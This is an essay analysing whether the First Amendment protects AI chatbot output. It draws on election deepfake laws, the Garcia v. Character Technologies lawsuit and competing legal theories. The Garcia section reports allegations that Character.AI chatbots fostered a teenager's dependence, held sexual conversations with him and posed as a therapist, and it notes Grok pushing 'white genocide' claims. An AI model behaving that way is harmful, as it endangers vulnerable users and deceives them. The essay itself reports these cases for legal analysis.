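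Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the uses of AI in elections they examined weren't deceptive, and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. They concluded that it makes more sense to look at why people want misinformation than to try to cut off the supply.

The study is limited as evidence about the law because WIRED could only collect cases that somebody had noticed, and the most successful fakes may go unnoticed. It also doesn't measure how many voters believed the fakes. Still, the first finding supports Mendez's concern about breadth, since a rule against all AI-made political content would have covered as much honest material as deceptive in this sample. The finding about cost is a weaker objection to California's law, whose definition also covers fakes made without AI. But neither law would cover a written lie or a real photograph with a false caption.

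Experts in the California litigation disagreed about how much deepfakes matter. One, testifying for the challengers, said that in studies, deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and trust compared with false text. The state's expert acknowledged that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited, but Mendez found the danger serious enough to give the state a compelling interest.

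The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* examines the evidence about AI's effect on elections and why the alarm spread. Its explanations include competition for attention, political opportunism, and genuine concern. It warns that exaggerating AI's effect could lead to poor policy and distract people from other harms. The alarm might also reduce trust in democracy, which is one of the harms California wanted to prevent.

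Some of the Knight First Amendment Institute's research supports leaving political lies unregulated, but the Institute's *Elections* page also lists "Democracy Harms and the First Amendment", an essay on how governments could regulate lies that damage democracy. Abdo did none of this research, and publishing it doesn't commit the Institute's lawyers to its conclusions.

### Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms

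The Knight First Amendment Institute has also looked beyond elections in a project called Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms, which it runs with the philosopher Seth Lazar, its senior AI adviser. The Institute says the project aims to study how advanced AI could threaten civil and political liberties, how social and technical measures could reduce the danger, and how AI might support democracy. It planned for the project to culminate in a symposium at Columbia and online on April 10 and 11, 2025.

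Two of the essays concern public discourse. In "AI and Democratic Publics", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that debates about AI and democracy focus too much on individual citizens and their beliefs. They are more interested in publics, the groups through which people come to understand their shared interests and act on them. If they are right, a law for removing false videos one at a time would not address much of what AI could change. Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, write about how AI agents could weaken or strengthen democratic institutions.

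The project's description takes no position on whether the First Amendment protects output. It names Lazar but not Abdo, and there is no sign that Abdo was involved.

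## Liability for what a chatbot says: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Christopher Kohls wrote a parody and used software for the voice, so he was clearly the speaker. No person writes a chatbot's answer to a question, so a court that wants to protect that answer has to explain whose rights are at stake. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was one of the first to face that problem, in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

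### The claims

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to her complaint, he became dependent on the app, mostly on its Game of Thrones characters, and his mental health declined over the following months. Some of the conversations were sexual, and one character posed as a licensed therapist. At the time, the app stores rated Character.AI suitable for children twelve and over.

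Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she said had helped build the technology. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because the output was speech that users had a right to receive. In ruling on that request, Conway had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true, and no court ever tested them at trial.

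### Conway's order

Conway ruled on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). She first considered whether the company could rely on its users' rights. A party to a lawsuit usually can't rely on someone else's rights, but courts often let sellers rely on their customers'. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who had to wait until 21 to buy weak beer that women could buy at 18. Conway treated Character Technologies like the vendor because Garcia's suit would restrict what the company could offer its users.

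The company still had to show that its output was speech. Garcia said it needed to prove an intention behind the words, while the company called the output "pure speech" that required no such proof, as the National Constitution Center reports. Conway agreed with the company that courts developed the intent test for conduct, such as burning a flag. But she thought that all speech has to express something, and she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM is a large language model.)

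The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) because games communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. Conway said the company hadn't explained how a chatbot resembles a game in that respect. She then cited Justice Barrett's question in Moody about whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. She thought Character.AI's output was closer to that example, so she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage."

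*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the defence lawyers probably took those last three words as an invitation to try again later. Conway refused to end the case early, but she did not hold that output has no protection. FIRE (2025) objected in an amicus brief that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" differ. That is a fair criticism of how much weight Conway put on the passage.

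Conway also let the product-liability claims go ahead, but only so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Age checks fit Conway's distinction well because a company can add them without changing the chatbot's output, but the stuttering fits poorly because it consists of words on the screen. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that books are products too and that a chatbot's only function is to talk.

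Character Technologies asked permission to appeal immediately. In January 2026, before any appeals court had decided whether chatbot output is speech, the company and Google agreed "in principle" to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. The settlement leaves open whether Conway would have changed her mind and whether a jury would have blamed the app.

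### The developer

The case for treating output as the developer's speech starts with how companies build chatbots. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) make this case in an amicus brief that supported the request to appeal but took no side on who should win. Staff choose the training data and often label it. They write rules about what the model should and shouldn't say. Reviewers then grade draft answers against the company's criteria, so a company that wanted its chatbot to oppose abortion could tell reviewers to reward answers critical of abortion. The company can also add standing instructions and canned refusals.

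The brief compares this with ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. If a user mentioned "my mother," ELIZA asked about other family members, but if a user mentioned "my father," it asked about him. The rules Weizenbaum wrote reflected his assumptions about families, although he couldn't have predicted every conversation. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology conclude that a speaker doesn't need perfect control over the final message.

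Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who advises the Center for AI Safety, worries that courts would strike down the most effective AI safety laws if output counted as fully protected speech. He argues that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. A game designer builds a game to tell a particular story, but a developer builds a chatbot to say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought of or would reject. If a user asks a chatbot for its favourite number, it could give any of infinitely many answers, hardly any of which would be the developer's own favourite.

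Salib also points out that developers don't write the code that produces the answers. The model learns it in training, and people can't read it well enough to predict what the model will say. He compares developers to parents, who shape how a child talks but don't speak through the child. He thinks the company can't be the speaker either, because a company's speech rights come from the people in it.

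Each side is right about some outputs. When a company writes a refusal and the chatbot repeats it, the company is plainly speaking. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology also cite Grok, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated prompts. They say its programmers had instructed it to. It is much harder to call an answer about how to boil an egg the company's message. Barthold tries to extend this reasoning to such answers by citing Google's Gemini, which in 2024 generated images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. He says people blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the opinions. But Google presumably didn't want to tell anyone that the Nazis were Black. The episode shows that a developer's values affect output, but it doesn't show that the developer means to say everything the chatbot produces.

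Developers have also been reluctant to claim a chatbot's words as their own. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) quotes a Google notice that Gemini's suggestions "don't represent Google's views." It is awkward for a company to disown an answer because it is wrong and also claim that answer as its own speech in court.

### The user

People often defend First Amendment protection for AI output by comparing AI to a camera or a word processor. Nobody thinks a photograph is the camera's work, or that a novelist loses protection by using a word processor. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology make a similar argument about a user who asks a chatbot for a polite email to a noisy neighbour. The user has decided what to say and to whom, and the chatbot helps with the wording.

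The comparison gets weaker as the user contributes less. A word processor shows the letters that someone types. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment, even though the camera records the details. But people usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Salib says the chatbot's answer is no more the asker's speech than a human's reply would be. Atkinson and colleagues add that even a skilful prompt only makes the desired result more likely.

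EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology take the argument too far in their brief when they cite a journalist whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to describe secret desires. The brief says the replies reflected his desire to create speech with that meaning, but they astonished him, so it is odd to call them his expression.

Whether a chatbot's output counts as the user's speech may depend more on what the user does with it than on the prompt. A candidate who asks for a speech, reads it and delivers it has adopted the words, whether a person or a chatbot drafted them. In Garcia, Sewell Setzer's messages were his own speech, but the chatbot's replies were not, at least in any ordinary sense. FIRE, however, calls the result of such exchanges "collaborative."

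### The listener

If the Constitution protects listening for its own sake, a listener's claim doesn't depend on finding an author. Barthold thinks this is the best argument for protecting output. He cites Martin v. Struthers (1943), in which the Supreme Court said a town could not decide for householders whether to receive leaflets at the door. He also cites Smith v. California (1959), in which a bookseller faced punishment for stocking an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that such a rule would make booksellers stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold says a state would do the same damage by pressing developers to restrict output.

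Barthold acknowledges that people wrote the leaflets and the books. He replies that the Court has also valued access to information apart from any speaker's interest in self-expression, and that a text's effect on the reader is what matters. FIRE reaches the same result but relies much less on this argument. It mostly contends that developers and users express themselves through output. It also says that the First Amendment protects people who consume speech as well as those who create it, but that argument works only if somebody has spoken.

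Atkinson and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model's output isn't speech, because speech requires a person who intends to communicate. Without speech, they say, listeners have no right to receive the output, just as nobody claims a constitutional right to hear a parrot. A city can remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds a deep message in its shape. They add that if every transmission of information counted as speech, the government would have to defend its rules for doorbells and smoke alarms in court. They accept that a developer who directs a model to produce a particular message may have some protection.

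They argue partly that models don't understand what they produce, a claim that gets harder to defend as the models improve. But their case doesn't depend on that claim, because they also hold that only humans have First Amendment rights. They would deny protection even to a self-aware gorilla that used sign language.

The parrot example is less helpful than it seems, because the government's reason for acting can threaten listeners even where there is no speaker. A city that bans parrots because of the noise isn't trying to control what anyone hears about politics. If it banned only parrots that had learned to insult the mayor, most people would see censorship without having to believe that parrots have rights.

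Salib takes a middle position, despite the title of his article. He accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in hearing from a source that has no rights of its own, and in using AI as a tool to produce their own speech. Courts would apply intermediate scrutiny or a milder test to laws that burden those interests, so listeners would have some protection, but less than they have for a human author's words.

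### A governor and a parent

Two hypothetical cases show how much the choice of legal ground matters. In one, a state forbids chatbots from criticising its governor. In the other, a parent sues a developer because a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice.

| Whose right? | The ban on criticism | The parent's suit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Strong if the company designed the chatbot to discuss politics frankly, weaker if the criticism just emerged from training | The company can call the advice its own speech, but then it has to answer for it |
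| The user's | Strong for a campaigner who wants a leaflet, weak for a voter who asks a question | Little help, since the child asked for advice and didn't write it |
| The listener's | Strong for everyone, because the state is choosing which opinions people may read | Relevant, but a court can weigh it against the danger to the child |

The ban should fail, most simply because of listeners' rights. A voter who asks whether the governor kept a promise loses something if the answer is banned, even if no human wrote it. The ban would probably also fail under Salib's approach, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to shield a governor from criticism. Atkinson and colleagues would have more trouble explaining why the ban should fail, which is a serious weakness in their position. They think users have at most a weak right to receive output, and a weak right may not stop a determined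 legislature.

The parent's suit is a much closer case. Courts have long refused to hold publishers, broadcasters and game makers liable for what their ideas led someone to do. FIRE cites a 1979 Florida case in which a judge rejected a claim that television violence had caused a boy to commit violence. But a broadcaster shows everyone the same programme, while a chatbot responds to what one person has just said. A court might reasonably find the chatbot's replies closer to personal advice.

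Barthold notes that the law doesn't usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide without a special relationship, such as custody. He concedes that a plaintiff might succeed by proving that a chatbot actively helped with the suicide, but he wants the standard to be high. Conway provisionally accepted a broader theory, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it.

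EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology say that protecting output wouldn't rule out liability or settle how strictly courts should review it. A court could therefore strike down the ban and still hear the parent's claim. Smith suggests that the court might draw the line at whether the company knew of the danger. Liability for every harmful answer would push developers to avoid whole subjects, while liability for ignoring a known danger would put less pressure on lawful output.

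### Borrowing a test from copyright

The Knight First Amendment Institute's blog has published one detailed proposal on the hardest version of this problem, in which a system produces and spreads output with almost no human involvement. In that post, "Of Slop and Swarms," Kate Crawford, a research professor at USC Annenberg, imagines a man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI." The system then chooses its targets, writes thousands of attack messages, posts them and tests which ones spread. If a state banned this, could he claim that the messages were protected speech?

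Crawford would borrow the answer from the US Copyright Office, which registers only works with a human author. Under its test, the Office first considers how much a person contributed creatively, relying on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the picture argued that the camera was the author, but the Court found that the photographer was, because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and draperies. The Office then considers whether the person could have predicted the result. An artist using a digital paintbrush can, but an image generator can turn one prompt into many different pictures.

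Under Crawford's version, a journalist who uses AI to tighten an op-ed is a speaker. An artist who works through hundreds of AI images and arranges some of them has protection for the selection and arrangement, but not for the images. The man with the swarm has no protection. A site that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with token human review presumably has none either, unless it can prove that its editors made real choices. To avoid deterring ordinary people, Crawford would let them show their contribution with drafts or chat logs, and the other side would then have to prove that the contribution was a pretence.

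Barthold's paper contains a possible objection to the second part of the test. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. Crawford could answer that Pollock threw the paint himself, so he easily passes the first part.

A better objection is that copyright and free speech law serve different purposes. If the Copyright Office refuses to register an AI image, everyone can still look at it and copy it more freely, but if a court rules that AI output isn't speech, the state may be able to suppress it. Crawford's test also applies to much more than swarms. A voter's question about the governor involves little human expression and produces an unpredictable answer, so the answer would fail the test and the ban on criticism might stand.

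Crawford replies that the cases on listeners' right to receive information involved human speakers, and that Murthy v. Missouri requires listeners to show a specific interest in specific content before they can sue. Crawford adds that AI output recombines things people have already said, which listeners can generally find elsewhere. The point about Murthy may defeat someone who claims a general right to hear from AI, but it is much weaker against a voter who asked a particular question and got a censored answer. The test would work better if courts used it only to decide whether the person behind a swarm can claim to be a speaker, and considered listeners separately.

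### Later rulings and Abdo's silence

As of 2026, no court seems to have settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In the closest ruling Crawford cites, a court rejected the animal-rights group PETA's claim to a right to listen to captive macaques. The ruling supports the view that a right to listen requires a human speaker, although chatbots, unlike macaques, answer questions about subjects such as tax and politics. Barrett's question has gained influence. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court both relied on it in 2025, in cases about social media.

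On March 26, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Department of War. That case concerned the company's own speech, which the First Amendment protects whether or not it protects anything written by Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

No public comment by Abdo has surfaced on Garcia, Crawford's proposal or the Anthropic ruling. Crawford is an outside scholar, so the post on the Institute's blog doesn't show what Abdo or the Institute's other lawyers think about AI output.
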